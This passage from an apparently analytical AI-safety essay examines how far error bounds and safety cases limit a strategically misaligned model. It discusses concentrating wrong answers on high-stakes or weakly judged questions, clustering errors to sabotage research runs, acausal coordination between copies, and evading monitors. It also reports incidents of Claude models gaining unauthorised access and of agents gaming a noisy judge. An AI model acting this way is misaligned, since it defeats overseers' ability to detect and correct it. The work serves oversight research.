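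The April update also mentions a model that has coherent bad goals but avoids anything likely to get it caught. It might do nothing, or act only in ways that nobody notices for months, so good behaviour in high-stakes use would not be enough to show that it was safe. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 or any weaker model had become like this without earlier failures giving some warning. It put less weight on the comparison with earlier models for Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability was larger than usual.

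Anthropic's confidence in its safeguards also depends on how often a model misbehaves. For harm that could still be reversed, the company argues that a model would probably need several attempts, that monitoring could see some of them, and that catching one would be enough for the company to respond. If monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50 attempts, but only a 10% chance of catching a model that makes a single attempt. The argument is therefore much stronger for a model that misbehaves often than for one that waits for a single important decision. Even 50 attempts may go unnoticed if they all exploit the same blind spot.

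These assessments leave out some errors that matter for the worked example. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) counted innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations as a possible route to catastrophe, but the April update and the August report exclude honest mistakes. Excluding them is reasonable in an assessment of misalignment, but it means that a low rating does not cover accidental concentration, which did almost as much harm as the deliberate worst case in the crude model of training.

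People also disagree about how much of the danger comes from rare misbehaviour. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, Rohan Subramani (2026) is about 90% confident that today's models do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. He still believes that misbehaviour on the remaining few could bring the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk comes from models with consistently bad goals, though rare bad goals make that outcome significantly more likely.

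### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating of the risk changed little until August 2026. The company called the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low but not negligible, according to *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the same rating in February 2026. In April it called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and in August it raised its rating to "low".

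Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the change from "very low" to "low". According to Mowshowitz, the company thought its separate claims would still support "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. The two explanations are compatible, since the incidents gave Anthropic reason to doubt its own monitoring.

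Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. A misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access when they should have had none. Mowshowitz points out that models had this unintended access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic discovered the three incidents only in a later review. The incident rate was therefore about 0.002%, below the 0.003% at which OpenAI's simulated deployments could detect a new kind of misbehaviour. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online.

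Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

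Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

A low rating that rests mainly on limited capability has to be revisited with every stronger model. Capability matters most for recognising stakes and erring selectively, and both should become easier as models improve. A model with no aim that wrong answers would serve would not strategically concentrate its errors, however capable it became, but METR found the evidence on whether models have such aims inadequate.

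### A test that would separate strategy from difficulty

A *matched-stakes test* is the method already suggested for telling strategic errors from accidental ones. It compares a model's answers to questions that differ in stakes but are equally hard, equally rare and equally well judged.

A tester could match difficulty by giving a model the same task in a low-stakes and a high-stakes setting. For example, the model could review the same flawed code once for a hobby website and once for a hospital's payment system. The tester would choose settings that were about equally common in training. To compare the quality of judging, the tester could plant known errors in both kinds of review and measure how often the judge notices them. If the model then overlooks the flaw more often when the code is for the hospital, lack of skill is a poor explanation.

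Many models probably try harder when a question seems important, which lowers their error rate and could offset any increase from strategic errors. The tester can separate the two effects by also varying whether a wrong answer would serve the model's suspected aim or work against it. Extra care should reduce errors in both cases, whereas strategy should increase them only where they serve the aim.

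Consider these invented error rates:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer serves the aim | 10% | 12% |
| A wrong answer works against the aim | 10% | 6% |

As the stakes rise, errors increase by 2 percentage points where they serve the aim and fall by 4 where they don't, and this 6-point gap is the sign of strategy. The gap isn't visible in the average over both rows, which falls from 10% to 9% and makes the model appear slightly more careful.

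Lynch and colleagues' labelling experiment makes part of this comparison. It keeps the transcript and the right answer fixed and varies which label would serve the model's apparent aim. It does not vary the stakes, for instance by telling the model that its label will affect one small experiment or every future model. The large changes they found therefore show that consequences can alter a model's answers, but not that bigger consequences alter them more. It is unclear whether anyone has run a version that also varies the stakes.

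The number of questions needed depends on the size of the effect. A model that lied on every high-stakes question and rarely on the matching low-stakes ones would stand out after ten pairs. A tester would need about 435 questions at each level of stakes to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. A rise from 5% to 6% would take about 8,200 at each level.

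The tester also has to guess the model's aim correctly. A test built around payments would miss a model whose only aim concerned how developers train its successors. The model must also treat the stated stakes as real, which it may not do if the hospital seems imaginary.

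## When an average error bound is enough for safety

A developer who can't find out which questions a model gets wrong may still be able to choose a deployment in which it matters little which ones they are. Suppose every wrong answer in the three-class example did one unit of harm. The worst policy within the loss budget would then do 0.0033 harm per question instead of 1.008, only about three times as much as random lying.

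### The low-stakes setting

Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, gives this idea a precise form. An AI makes a series of T decisions, and its developers keep retraining it on the decisions it has already faced. Two quantities determine how much can go wrong in the meantime:

- ρ is the most damage that one decision can do. More exactly, it is the largest possible difference in expected value between two outputs at the same step, assuming that the AI behaves as intended at every later step.
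- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. By the time the AI makes decision t + k, it has trained on everything up to decision t.

This ρ has nothing to do with the one in the theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, where it measures the stability of an argument.

The goal is for the AI's total value to fall short of an aligned model's by at most a constant times ρk√T, written O(ρk√T). This shortfall is called *regret*. Total regret may keep growing, but the bound on average regret per decision is proportional to ρk/√T, which shrinks as the AI makes more decisions. Since total regret can never exceed ρT, the bound is informative only when √T is larger than k, ignoring the constant. If developers retrain after every 1,000 decisions (k = 1,000), the bound becomes informative only after more than a million decisions. After 100 million, average regret is at most a tenth of ρ, again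 ignoring the constant.

A deployment is low-stakes if ρk, the damage the AI could do before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake. Recommending films would be low-stakes. A deployment would be high-stakes if the AI could empty a company's accounts in one transaction, or could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people, because retraining would come too late to prevent the damage.

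Low-stakes deployments can still go badly. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. If people could not understand what the AI was doing, their situation could gradually get worse, and retraining would not help unless the training reward reflected the damage.

### Why retraining on real decisions helps

Questions that are more common in use than in training are attractive for a misaligned AI to lie about. Retraining on the questions people ask makes the training distribution μ follow the deployment distribution ν, with a delay of k decisions.

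Suppose a model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If developers retrain it continually, its first bad decisions in January 2032 become training data, and it does at most ρk of damage before training begins to correct it. Developers don't have to foresee the trigger, but they must be able to tolerate k bad decisions.

To argue for the regret bound, Christiano first divides the total regret into one part per decision. The part for decision t is the difference in value between an aligned model taking over from the AI just before that decision and taking over just after it. The two cases differ only in which model makes decision t, so this difference is the value lost by leaving that decision to the AI, and it is at most ρ. Adding the differences over all decisions gives the total regret.

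The argument then uses a result about gradient descent from the theory of online learning, which studies learners that must act before they see how well they did. The result requires the loss to be *convex*, or bowl-shaped. Write wₜ for the model's parameters at step t, w* for the best fixed parameters and gₜ for the slope of the loss at wₜ. If the loss is convex, then

loss(wₜ) − loss(w*) ≤ gₜ · (wₜ − w*).

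Gradient descent uses only the local slope, and by this inequality the slope limits how much worse the current parameters can be than the best ones. Suppose the parameters start at a distance D from w*, no slope is steeper than G, and each update has step size η. Adding the inequality over all T steps gives a total excess loss of at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. Choosing η = D/(G√T) reduces this bound to DG√T, which is the source of the √T in Christiano's goal.

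If the loss isn't convex, its slope can be zero at a local minimum far above the lowest point, and training can get stuck there. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, says the convergence proofs usually don't apply to the models people use today.

Christiano accepts this but still expects a similar bound to hold. He argues that imperfect training limits aligned and misaligned models alike, so a model should be compared with the best one that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method would also need an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than a misaligned one. The experiments he knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with his view, and he was prepared to change his mind if later ones were not. Guan and Hou's debate experiment, in which one player's accuracy never rose, is a reason for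 caution, although their models were small.

The argument also assumes a perfect training objective. Christiano acknowledges that nobody can calculate the true value of each decision, because that value may depend on facts that emerge years later. If developers use a judge's verdict instead, retraining won't remove errors that the judge doesn't penalise, however often they repeat it.

### A safety case for an automated researcher

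Buhl and colleagues build their safety case around an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for about 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper. Each run replaces one to two weeks of human labour, and the developers reset the data centre afterwards. A second copy of the model advises the developers but cannot run code, and it needs a separate safety case.

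The argument for the agent has four main claims:

| Claim | Proposed support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium that no very different policy would improve on much | Training has levelled off, and the model is not avoiding strategies that would earn more reward | Nobody knows how to establish the second point reliably |
| At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | A proof about the debate protocol, and tests of human judges | Judges may make systematic errors |
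| During use, the error rate does not rise above ε, which is slightly larger than ε′ | Continual retraining | Retraining must be frequent enough, and the agent must not be able to disable it |
| An error rate of ε cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome | Isolation, checks on finished papers and an estimate of how many bad actions serious harm requires | Separate runs might coordinate |

Here ε limits the share of wrong actions, whereas a loss budget limits lost reward. If the expected penalty for a wrong action is 0.5, a loss budget of 0.001 allows an error rate of up to 0.002.

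Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques can support a strong version of this argument. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that none of the oversight methods people are applying definitely work at scale. Retraining also can't ensure that human judgement remains reliable on new kinds of question. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) posted the safety case on a forum, a commenter worried that debate would put simulated human judges in very unfamiliar situations. The reply broadly agreed and proposed looking for protocols that report uncertainty when this happens. Such a protocol would be of little use if the questions that matter most are too unfamiliar.

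For cases where harm varies in size, Buhl and colleagues suggest extending the regret bound to

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The first term covers errors the model makes while adapting to new questions, and the second covers errors that remain after it has adapted. Per decision, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, but the second stays at ρε′. With ρ = 1,000 and ε′ = 0.001, the second term equals 1, which is the harm per question from lying on every high-stakes question in the worked example. With ρ = 1 and the same ε′, it equals 0.001.

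The term ρε′ is calculated as if every remaining error did the greatest possible damage, so strategically concentrating errors cannot make it larger. An average error bound is therefore enough for safety when people can accept a long-run loss of ρε′ per decision and can survive the damage done while the model adapts. The safety case for the research agent rests on the same worst-case assumption.

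### How many bad actions sabotage would take

The main version of the safety case divides outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Buhl and colleagues consider three routes to an unacceptable outcome: false research papers, malicious code hidden in the agent's output, and the agent's escape from the data centre. They work out the argument only for false papers, which an agent could produce by faking data, running misleading experiments or including faulty code. They propose to show that effective sabotage needs at least Z bad actions, and that an agent with an error rate of ε cannot take that many in one run.

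Developers check the finished paper repeatedly to make sabotage harder. They train a "checker" version of the model to assess the paper through debate on questions such as whether it contains untrue claims. They then repeat the debate n times and use the paper only if it passes every time.

How much repeating the debate helps depends on why false papers pass. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each debate, independently of the others, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five. But if 1% of false papers contain a flaw that no debate would expose, at least 1% will pass however many debates are held. Adding debates also rejects more honest papers. If each debate independently rejects 5% of honest papers, five debates reject about 23% of them.

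A paper can also mislead without containing an untrue claim. Buhl and colleagues therefore hold debates about the agent's individual actions as it prepares the paper, though they expect this to reduce the risk only somewhat. Pfau describes a related problem in which each answer in a long series could be reasonable, but together the answers steer researchers away from a promising direction or prepare a codebase for a later backdoor. His team has considered a game that would make a model's choice among equally good answers appear random under a limited set of tests, leaving the model less room to pursue a hidden aim.

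Z would come from threat modelling, which means working out what an attacker would need to do. Buhl and colleagues point out that Z could fall during deployment because retraining may make the agent more capable.

Harm that requires several bad actions doesn't fit easily into Christiano's definition. In the personal notes *Low vs high stakes alignment*, awestover asks how to classify a catastrophe that needs 100 preconditions, none of them harmful alone. Because ρ is defined assuming good behaviour at every later step, the first 99 steps may lose almost no value, while the hundredth loses all of it. The setting then has a large ρ, even though a small number of decisions could not cause the catastrophe from a fresh start. The Z argument has the same structure. It depends on keeping the number of bad actions below a threshold, so bounding their average rate is not enough.

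### How clustering defeats the average

Buhl and colleagues don't give a value for Z. Suppose that Z = 10, that each run contains 1,000 actions, and that the error rate is at its limit of ε = 0.001. The average run then contains one error. If errors occur independently, the chance that a run contains at least ten is

P(X ≥ 10) ≈ Σⱼ≥₁₀ e⁻¹/j! ≈ 0.00000011,

or about one in nine million.

But a limit on the average does not make errors independent. Over 100 runs, the agent takes 100,000 actions and can make 100 errors without exceeding the limit. It could distribute them in several ways:

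| How the errors occur | Errors over 100 runs | Largest number in one run | Runs with at least 10 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | About 100 | Usually 3 to 5 | Almost certainly none |
| Ten in each of ten runs | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| All in one run | 100 | 100 | 1 |

With an average error rate of 0.001, an agent that puts all its errors in one run exceeds Z tenfold. To sabotage as many runs as possible at the same average rate, it would put exactly ten errors in each of a tenth of the runs.

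No agent within the limit can sabotage more than a tenth of its runs. If a fraction f of runs contain at least Z errors, those runs alone contribute an average of at least fZ errors per run. With n actions per run, the average cannot exceed nε, so

f ≤ nε/Z = 1,000 × 0.001/10 = 0.1.

The average bound therefore guarantees only that at most one run in ten reaches Z, whereas the chance would be one in nine million if errors were independent. Lowering the guaranteed limit to one in a million would require reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000, to 0.00000001. Making sabotage harder also helps much less than it would if errors were independent. Raising Z from 10 to 20 would reduce the chance under independence to less than one in a quintillion, but the guaranteed limit would fall only from 10% to 5%.

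One fix is to keep the number of errors in every run below ten. Limiting the expected number is not enough, because an agent could make ten errors with a probability of one in ten and none otherwise, which averages only one error per run. Developers might enforce a stricter limit by stopping a run as soon as the judge flags a bad action, but this has the same weakness as Anthropic's monitoring if all ten errors exploit the same blind spot in the judge.

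Another possible repair is to isolate runs so that they can't coordinate. Isolation has to prevent ten runs from each contributing one bad action to a shared plan, and also prevent the agent from saving its errors for one chosen run. The agent can save its errors this way without any communication between runs. Suppose one run in 100 concerns ways to detect deceptive models. An agent whose policy is to sabotage only that research can put all 100 errors in that run, even if every run starts with an empty memory.

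Isolation also doesn't stop an agent that randomly sabotages one run in ten, because its runs can be independent of each other. To justify the figure of one in nine million, developers would also need evidence that errors within a run are close to independent.

### Coordination between separate runs

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails if runs can coordinate, because errors could then accumulate until they amounted to sabotage. Their main protection is resetting the agent and the data centre after each run. They warn that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that runs might coordinate *acausally*, without exchanging information. Copies of the same model may reason alike, so each can act on what it predicts the others will do. They suggest adding measures against suspicious correlations between outputs over long periods, but don't develop any. They also note that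 a complete safety case would have to rule out secret coordination between the agent and the copy that advises developers.

Experiments with recent research agents give some indication of how similar separate runs can be. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes experiments at Arcadia Impact in which teams of Claude agents were scored on alignment research tasks. One task was to train a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The scoring test was too easy, so the agents devised harder ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with one fewer agent, the new team also concluded that the test was too easy, built stronger attacks and tried strategies equivalent to the first team's.

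In another task, a team of agents had to gather evidence for a blog post claiming that Claude's opinions were taking over the AI safety community. The agents found that the AI judge's scores were noisy and began resubmitting the same work, hoping for a lucky high score. A second team, using a different Claude model and running for 16 hours instead of 6, behaved similarly. Both teams independently examined the same software project and calculated what share of its changes Claude had written, though nobody had suggested it.

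These similarities don't show that the agents were coordinating, because the tasks and instructions were the same and the researchers reran each task only once. But the results undermine the assumption that separate runs fail independently. Bowkis and colleagues give a general reason to expect correlated errors, which is that agents share weights, training data and any systematic faults in the reward they trained on. If one run finds a weakness in the judge, other runs may well find it too.

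Short runs don't necessarily prevent long plans either. Irving argues that models trained on tasks lasting a week or a month might still learn to carry out a takeover lasting years, because such a plan may consist of parts that each take less than a week. Resetting the data centre removes the agent's working files, but the company keeps the papers and may give them to later runs. A policy could use those papers to continue a plan that no single run had time to finish.

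### Deployments that are not low-stakes

Many important uses of AI do not fit Christiano's setting. For example, an agent that controls a power grid could do serious damage with one command. Buhl and colleagues concede that the low-stakes claim will probably fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. A few bad actions by such a system could cause an unacceptable outcome, and retraining could come too late to keep the error rate down. A model that had only pretended to be aligned during training could do irreversible damage before developers corrected it.

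They reply that some deployments with large consequences may still be low-stakes. Early systems with roughly human-level abilities could work under careful restrictions and do alignment research that helps make later systems safe. That is plausible for an agent that suggests experiments for people to repeat, because people can find mistakes before relying on the results. It is less plausible for an agent whose paper people use to decide whether a new model is safe to release. A misleading paragraph may do no damage inside the data centre, but the estimate of ρ has to include the decisions people make after reading it.

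Buhl and colleagues also hope that evidence for their first two claims would help in high-stakes settings. For instance, methods for finding situations where a model would behave badly could supply training questions that resemble real use. They add that proof of a low error rate is a reason to put significant weight on the model having roughly the intended goals. Such proof would make those goals more likely but wouldn't guarantee them, since a policy that lied only on high-stakes questions would also have a low error rate.

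Buhl and colleagues' most concrete proposal is to screen candidate actions on important questions. The AI proposes many possible actions, and developers use debate to evaluate each one, then retrain the AI on the results before anyone carries out an action. A question that arises only once in use can then provide many training examples while the AI's mistakes are still harmless. Buhl and colleagues think this might keep the error rate under control in unfamiliar situations, but would only partly solve the problem that a single bad action can be catastrophic.

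Suppose the AI in the three-class example proposes 100 actions for each high-stakes question and one for every other question. High-stakes proposals then make up 9% of the total. If the loss budget of 0.001 applies to the average over all proposals, the AI can be dishonest in at most 2.2% of the high-stakes ones. If developers choose one of the 100 actions at random, the worst possible harm is 0.022 per question, instead of 1.008. This works only if developers know which questions are high-stakes and the judge can assess an action before seeing its consequences.

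Choosing the proposal with the highest score could undo most of this improvement. Suppose the judge notices half of dishonest proposals and finds the other half slightly more convincing than any honest one. About 1.1% of proposals are then both dishonest and highly rated. If these proposals occur independently, two thirds of sets of 100 contain at least one, and developers who always choose the top score will choose a dishonest proposal from each of those sets. Choosing at random among the proposals that pass would keep the chance of a dishonest action at about 1.1%, but developers would lose the benefit of picking the best idea. Neither method limits lies that the judge never penalises, because the AI can put the same lie in all 100 proposals without using any of its loss budget.

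## What weighting training by stakes guarantees

Proposing 100 actions for each high-stakes question gives those questions more weight in training, but the number 100 is arbitrary. Research on *cost-sensitive learning*, which covers cases where some mistakes are worse than others, gives an exact rule for how much weight each question should get.

### The weighting rule

The best decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as how likely it is. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that is right to refuse a large credit card transaction even though it is probably legitimate. If approving a fraud costs the bank nine times as much as refusing an honest customer, it should refuse whenever the chance of fraud is above 10%, but an ordinary learning algorithm, which maximizes accuracy, refuses only above 50%.

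Elkan proves which mix of training examples corrects this. Here the bank should keep all the frauds and only one ninth of the legitimate transactions. A transaction with a 10% chance of being fraudulent then appears to have a 50% chance, so the ordinary algorithm starts refusing transactions at the right point.

Zadrozny, Langford and Abe (2003), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting*, covered costs that differ from one example to the next. Applied to an oversight game, their rule is to train on question x with frequency

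μₛ(x) = ν(x)s(x)/S, where S = Σₓ ν(x)s(x) is the average stakes.

If a(x) is the probability of a wrong answer to x, then

Σₓ ν(x)s(x)a(x) = S · Σₓ μₛ(x)a(x).

The left side is the expected harm in use, and the right side is S times the average error rate in weighted training. Minimising that error rate therefore minimises the harm.

The developer could apply the weights in three ways. In the three-class example, a million ordinary questions include only about 1,000 high-stakes ones. The developer could repeat those, or keep all of them and discard most of the others, which would leave 2,075 questions. The developer could also keep the questions as they are and multiply the reward on each by s(x)/S, which is 482 for a high-stakes question and about 0.5 for a routine one. All three methods give the same average loss. But repetition adds no new information, discarding wastes data, and a large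 multiplier lets a single noisy verdict change the model a lot.

Elkan also warns that changing the mix of training examples has little effect on some learning methods. For those, he recommends training on the original data, then using the probabilities the model estimates to account for how bad each error would be. A developer could similarly ask a model how confident it is and be more cautious when the stakes are high. That would help with honest mistakes, but a strategic policy could misreport its confidence on the questions where it lies.

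### A bound on the harm

Suppose weighted training keeps the average loss within the budget, so that Σₓ μₛ(x)c(x)a(x) ≤ ε. Let c_min be the lowest expected penalty on any question. Since c(x) is never below c_min, the weighted error rate is at most ε/c_min. Multiplying by S gives

harm ≤ S · ε / c_min.

Without weighting, and with μ = ν, the same argument gives the same formula with the highest stakes in place of S. In the example, the highest stakes are 1,000 and S is 2.075. The next table shows what the policy can gain from each class under weighting.

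| Class | Share of questions in use | Share of weighted training | Loss from lying on the whole class | Harm from lying on the whole class | Harm per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 98% | 47% | 0.425 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| Hard to judge | 1.9% | 5% | 0.014 | 0.095 | 6.9 |
| High-stakes | 0.1% | 48% | 0.241 | 1 | 4.2 |

With ε = 0.001, the worst policy lies on about 7% of the hard-to-judge questions and on no others. It causes 0.007 harm per question, compared with 1.008 without weighting. Reducing the harm to 0.007 without weighting would require a loss budget of about 0.0000035. Lying at random now causes 0.003 harm per question, so concentrating the lies only about doubles the harm, rather than multiplying it by 430 as before.

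The harm per unit of loss is S/c(x), which no longer depends on a question's own stakes. It varies only with how weak the judge is on that question, so the policy moves its errors to the hard-to-judge class.

Weighted training may well level off at a higher loss, because high-stakes questions can be harder to learn. The example leaves a large margin for this, since the average loss would have to reach about 0.23 before the policy could do as much harm as it did without weighting.

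If the judge never penalises lies on some of the questions, c_min is zero and the bound is infinite, however heavily the developer weights those questions. If the judge prefers the wrong answer to a question, giving that question more weight makes training teach the wrong answer faster.

The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues also applies to weighted training, because it holds for any distribution of questions. The error rate under the weighted distribution is below 5ε, so the harm is below 5εS, or about 0.010 for ε = 0.001. This bound doesn't depend on c_min, but the provability and stability conditions become harder to meet. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, each condition may fail on at most one in 256,000 questions drawn from the weighted distribution. High-stakes questions make up 48% of that distribution, so a stable argument may be missing for at most one high-stakes question in about 123,000,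 compared with one in 256 without weighting.

### When the stakes estimates are wrong

In practice, developers have to weight questions by estimated stakes ŝ(x). Writing Ŝ for the average of these estimates, the bound becomes

harm ≤ Ŝ · (ε / c_min) · maxₓ s(x)/ŝ(x).

Overestimating all stakes tenfold changes nothing, because Ŝ rises by the same factor as the ratio falls. The damage comes from questions whose stakes the developer underestimates relative to the others. These are the worst outcomes in the three-class example for various mistakes:

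| Mistake in the estimates | Worst harm per question |
|---|---|
| None | 0.007 |
| All high-stakes questions rated 100 instead of 1,000 | 0.024 |
| Half of the hard-to-judge questions rated 1,000 instead of 5 | 0.038 |
| 1% of high-stakes questions taken for routine ones | 0.017 |
| Half of high-stakes questions taken for routine ones | 0.504 |

If the developer rates the whole high-stakes class ten times too low, the worst harm is still more than 40 times smaller than without weighting. Mistaking routine questions for high-stakes ones also weakens the protection fairly little, even when these false alarms outnumber the real high-stakes questions nearly ten to one. Missing high-stakes questions is far worse. If the developer mistakes half of them for routine ones, the policy can lie on all of that half and use only 0.00016 of its loss budget.

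Weighting even makes the missed questions slightly rarer in training, reducing their share from 0.05% to 0.03%, because the recognised ones make up so much of the training data. The general bound on harm is 5.25, which doesn't help here because a policy that lied on every question would cause only 2.075.

*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) studies how errors in estimated weights affect what an algorithm learns. The analysis relies on a form of stability, roughly that similar weights lead to similar results. A policy that follows the threshold rule lacks this stability, because a small change in the weights can move all its lies from one class to another.

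So the developer's main task is to find the high-stakes questions, and rating them precisely matters less. A probe that estimates stakes from a model's activations might catch high-stakes questions that people overlook. But if the model being trained helps rate the questions, a misaligned model could gain a great deal by rating a few dangerous ones as routine.

### Protecting the worst group

A developer who can sort questions into kinds but doesn't know their stakes could use *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO). Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, choose the model θ that does best on its worst group:

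min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g. This is equivalent to a game in which an opponent chooses the mix of groups after seeing the model. The algorithm plays the game in small steps, moving weight towards groups with a high loss and then updating the model with those weights.

If this training reduces the loss in each of the three classes to 0.001, the policy can lie on at most 0.11% of routine questions, 0.33% of hard-to-judge ones and 0.2% of high-stakes ones. The harm is then at most 0.0034, about half the worst case under stakes-weighting, and the developer doesn't have to estimate the stakes. But a loss of 0.001 in every class is a stricter requirement than an average loss of 0.001.

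The protection also depends on how the developer draws the groups. If one group contains all questions about payment systems, and only one in a hundred of those is high-stakes, a limit of 0.001 on the group's loss still allows the model to lie on a fifth of the high-stakes ones, causing a harm of about 0.2. Smaller groups would help, but the algorithm's guaranteed progress is slower when there are more groups.

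A different problem arises if no policy can do well on one of the groups. Suppose the judge rejects good answers to hard-to-judge questions so often that even the best policy has a loss of 0.1 on them. The worst group's loss then can't fall below 0.1, so a policy can lie on a fifth of high-stakes questions, for a loss of 0.1 there, and still be optimal. The developer could instead measure how far each group's loss is above the lowest achievable for that group, but would have to estimate that lowest loss.

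Group DRO adjusts its weights throughout training. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed weighting can produce the same model if the loss is convex. For non-convex losses, they construct a case where the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to a loss of 1.0. The harm bound for stakes-weighting still holds, because it covers any policy within the loss budget, but a fixed weighting may not find the policy with the best worst-group performance.

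*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups questions automatically by how often the model currently succeeds. With an unreliable judge, lies that fooled the judge would count as successes, and the method would group those questions with the easy ones.

### Protecting the worst fraction of questions

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) requires neither stakes nor groups. *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) defines it as the average of the worst fraction α of losses, so that α = 1 gives the ordinary average. Training can use an equivalent formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev, which *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives as

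CVaR_α(L) = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/α }.

For a given cut-off t, this is an ordinary average that counts only the part of each loss above t.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives another definition of CVaR, which connects it to stakes. CVaR is the highest expected loss that an opponent could cause by making any outcome up to 1/α times more likely. Stakes-weighting makes a high-stakes question 482 times more common, so a developer who knows only that no question's stakes exceed 482 times the average can set α = 1/482, or about 0.2%. If CVaR at that level is at most 0.001, the harm is at most 0.007, whichever questions turn out to be high-stakes.

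This is very hard to achieve. Answering the same 0.2% of questions wrongly every time would break the limit even if they were all about film release dates. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show that for a model that always gives the same answer to the same question, and counts simply as right or wrong,

CVaR_α = min(1, average error rate / α).

Keeping CVaR at 0.001 then requires an average error rate below about 0.000002. Minimising the average already minimises CVaR for such a model, so the new objective adds nothing.

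Randomised models can do better. Zhai and colleagues give the example of five classifiers that are each 90% accurate, with at least four of them right on every question. Any one of them used alone has a 100% error rate on its worst 10% of questions. Choosing one at random for each question reduces that rate to 20% and keeps average accuracy at 90%. This would protect high-stakes questions only if the models failed on different ones, which is doubtful for copies trained with the same judge.

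### Choosing the distribution against the worst policy

A developer who knows the stakes and also the expected penalties can improve on stakes-weighting. The policy gains ν(x)s(x)/(μ(x)c(x)) per unit of loss and lies where this return is highest. Training more often on that class lowers its return but raises the others, since the shares have to add up to 100%. The highest return is as low as possible when all the returns are equal, which requires

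μ*(x) proportional to ν(x)s(x)/c(x).

This is the *minimax* choice, which minimises the maximum harm. In the example, it gives a training mix of 32% routine questions, 9% hard-to-judge ones and 59% high-stakes ones. Any way of using up the budget now does harm of 0.0034, so the policy gains nothing by concentrating its lies. Stakes-weighting is the special case in which all penalties are equal.

The formula breaks down where the judge can barely tell good answers from bad ones. As c(x) approaches zero on some question, μ*(x) approaches 100%, and the developer would devote almost all of training to a question where the model learns almost nothing from the judge's verdicts.

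### Where the judge should look hardest

Weighting raises μ(x), while more careful judging raises c(x). Dividing limited judging effort resembles a problem in *security games*, where a defender with too few guards faces an attacker who can observe how often each target is guarded. *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) presents methods for problems such as assigning air marshals to flights. One method guards the most valuable target until attacking it is no better for the attacker than attacking the next most valuable one. It then guards both, adding further targets in the same way until the guards run out.

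Suppose there is one guard for three targets, which are worth 10, 6 and 3 to an attacker when unguarded and nothing when guarded. The best plan is to guard the first target 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5%, choosing at random each day. Attacking either is then worth 3.75 on average, so the third target, which is worth only 3, needs no guard.

To equalise the attacker's return, the judge spends effort until every class of questions offers the policy the same harm per unit of loss. Effort alone can't achieve this when μ = ν, because even perfect judging of high-stakes questions leaves the worst harm at 1.000. After stakes-weighting, the return is S/c(x), so the judge should aim for the same penalty on every question.

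In the example, the average penalty in weighted training is about 0.68. Suppose that moving effort from routine questions to the other two kinds raised their penalties as much as it lowered the routine penalty. The judge could then bring all three penalties to 0.68 and cut the worst harm from 0.007 to 0.0031. Hard-to-judge questions probably need more effort for the same gain. If they needed three times as much, the results would be about the same, with a common penalty of 0.65 and a worst harm of 0.0032, because these questions make up only 5% of weighted training.

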